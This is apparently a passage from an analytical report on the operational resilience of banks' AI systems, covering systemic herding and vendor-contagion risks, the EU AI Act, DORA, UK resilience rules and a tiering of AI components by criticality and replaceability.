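One bank's tests can't show what happens when many banks fail together. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a Bank of England staff paper by Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, distinguishes weaknesses inside a firm from weaknesses of the financial system, such as firms' dependence on each other and on the same technology. A bank can pass every test of its own fallback and still be unable to make payments because the receiving banks are down.

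Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England is running scenario analyses and simulations of AI's effects on the financial system. They focus on herding, in which many AI agents sell at once and worsen a fall in prices. A benchmark scores each model by itself, so it can't detect herding. A model that gives the best answer every time might even make herding more likely if every firm used it.

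*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found this pattern in a simulated financial market. More capable models behaved more alike and were less likely to correct one another. Their agreement helped prices reach the right level when the information they shared was accurate, but made the market worse when it was false. The simulation covered one kind of market, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds in other fields. Using different models may not be enough to prevent shared failures. Members of the AI Consortium noted that agents that work fast and depend on the same services can fail together even if their underlying models differ.

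*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates attacks on AI vendors in a banking system with 60 vendors, 220 banks, about 2,500 service links between them and 1,400 loans or other exposures between banks. When an attacker compromises a vendor, the problem spreads along the service links, and banks that lose money may then fail to pay one another. Losses depended sharply on how long it took to install a repair. Most simulated incidents did limited damage, but a few did a great deal.

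Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software to banks. The model uses synthetic data, so it can't predict the losses of any real banking system. Its results also depend on repair time, which favours fast repairs, but hurried patches may have caused some of the outages of November 2026. A more useful stress test would include the chance that a repair breaks something. It would also need real data on which banks use which vendors, and only a regulator can make firms hand over those data.

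### What the European and British rules require

Two kinds of rules apply to a bank's AI. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to people. Operational resilience rules cover a firm's services and any technology those services depend on.

| Rule | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
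| AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack | The same |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must manage technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and control their dependence on suppliers | In force since January 2025 |
| UK operational resilience rules | Financial firms must keep disruption to important services within limits they have set in advance | Fully in force since March 2025 |

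A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's dates, which were originally in August 2026 and August 2027. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to use it. It also mentions automation bias, but it sets no minimum for how many errors those people must catch. A screen that warned the clerk about automation bias and had a clear stop button might satisfy the article, even if the clerk caught only 20% of the agent's mistakes.

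Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this, and requires protection against attempts to manipulate a system's inputs or training data.

Probably neither article would apply to the payment desk. The Act lists deciding whether a person is creditworthy as a high-risk use, but not correcting account numbers. DORA or the British rules would apply, because both cover the bank's payment services whatever technology the bank uses.

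The British rules require a bank to identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the bank can accept before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. The bank must then show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. For the payment desk, it might decide that no wage or rent payment can be more than one working day late. The rules let the bank choose its fallback, but make it much harder to operate without one.

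British regulators do not plan separate rules for AI. An official at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told Parliament's Treasury Committee that existing rules gave it enough "regulatory bite", according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The committee disagreed and said the authorities were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said regulators should consider circuit breakers for faulty AI models across a whole market. *Agents of Change, Indeed* quotes her as adding that a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic".

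### How critical and how replaceable

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that rules on trustworthy AI don't cover operational resilience. A bank's AI system can be accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, and the bank may still have no way to carry on without it. Shelby says that separate departments usually handle the two subjects. A model-risk team checks whether the AI works well, while an operations team plans for outages and may never include the AI in its plans.

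His remedy is to classify each AI component by how critical it is and how easily the bank could replace it. A component is substitutable if the bank could switch to another model or provider in a reasonable time, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and irreducible if there is no workable alternative.

| Tier | How critical | How replaceable | What the firm should do |
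|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit, and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set limits for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch that it does not become critical |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Use ordinary monitoring |

In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. The model is in tier 2 if the bank keeps the old rules in working order, but it moves to tier 1 if the bank deletes them to save money, even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

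A tier can also depend on how long an outage lasts. At the payment desk, the clerks can keep up by hand for only a few days, so the agents are in tier 2 for a short outage and in tier 1 for a long one. If the clerks turn out to be slower than the plan assumes and miss due dates on the first day, the fallback is what Shelby calls fictional, and the agents belonged in tier 1 all along.

The matrix can also make a dependency look safer than it is. A component may count as substitutable because there is a second model provider, even if both providers run on the same cloud and could fail together. A component's tier doesn't show how often the component is wrong. An agent that sorts letters by subject might be in tier 4 because a clerk could easily do the job, and nobody would watch it closely enough to notice that it had begun sending fraud reports to the wrong team.

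The legal texts support part of Shelby's argument. Article 14 requires that someone be able to stop an AI system, but it doesn't require the service to continue afterwards. Article 15 comes closer to resilience than Shelby's sharp division suggests, since it mentions backups and fail-safe plans. But it applies to the AI system, not the bank's service, and it doesn't address whether the bank could manage without its provider.

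The text of the resilience rules covers more than whether a service is available, which weakens Shelby's criticism of them. He writes that they measure availability, so they would miss a model that keeps answering but is increasingly wrong. Many firms may apply them that way, but the FCA defines an impact tolerance by a length of time together with any other relevant measure, so a bank can already add a limit on wrong payments. DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of data as well as to its availability, though whether a model's accidental misreading counts is open to argument.

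A second limit would matter at the payment desk. Suppose the bank tolerates at most one day's delay and ten wrong payments a day. After a bad update, the desk might send 15 wrong payments in one day without any interruption. That would break only the second limit, so the bank would be required to have a plan for that case.

Much of the gap is therefore in how firms apply the rules, as Shelby partly acknowledges when he says they clearly cover AI. He does not count how many firms leave AI off their resilience registers, so the size of the problem is unknown. A supervisor could find out by asking each bank for a list of its AI components and a list of what its important services depend on, then comparing the two.

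When many banks depend on one provider, no bank can fix the problem alone. Since 2023, British law has allowed the Treasury to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system as critical third parties, which regulators can then supervise directly. Ministers told the Treasury Committee in 2025 that they had not designated any technology companies. The committee asked them to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Until they do, a regulator can require a bank to plan for the loss of its model provider but has no such direct power over the provider.
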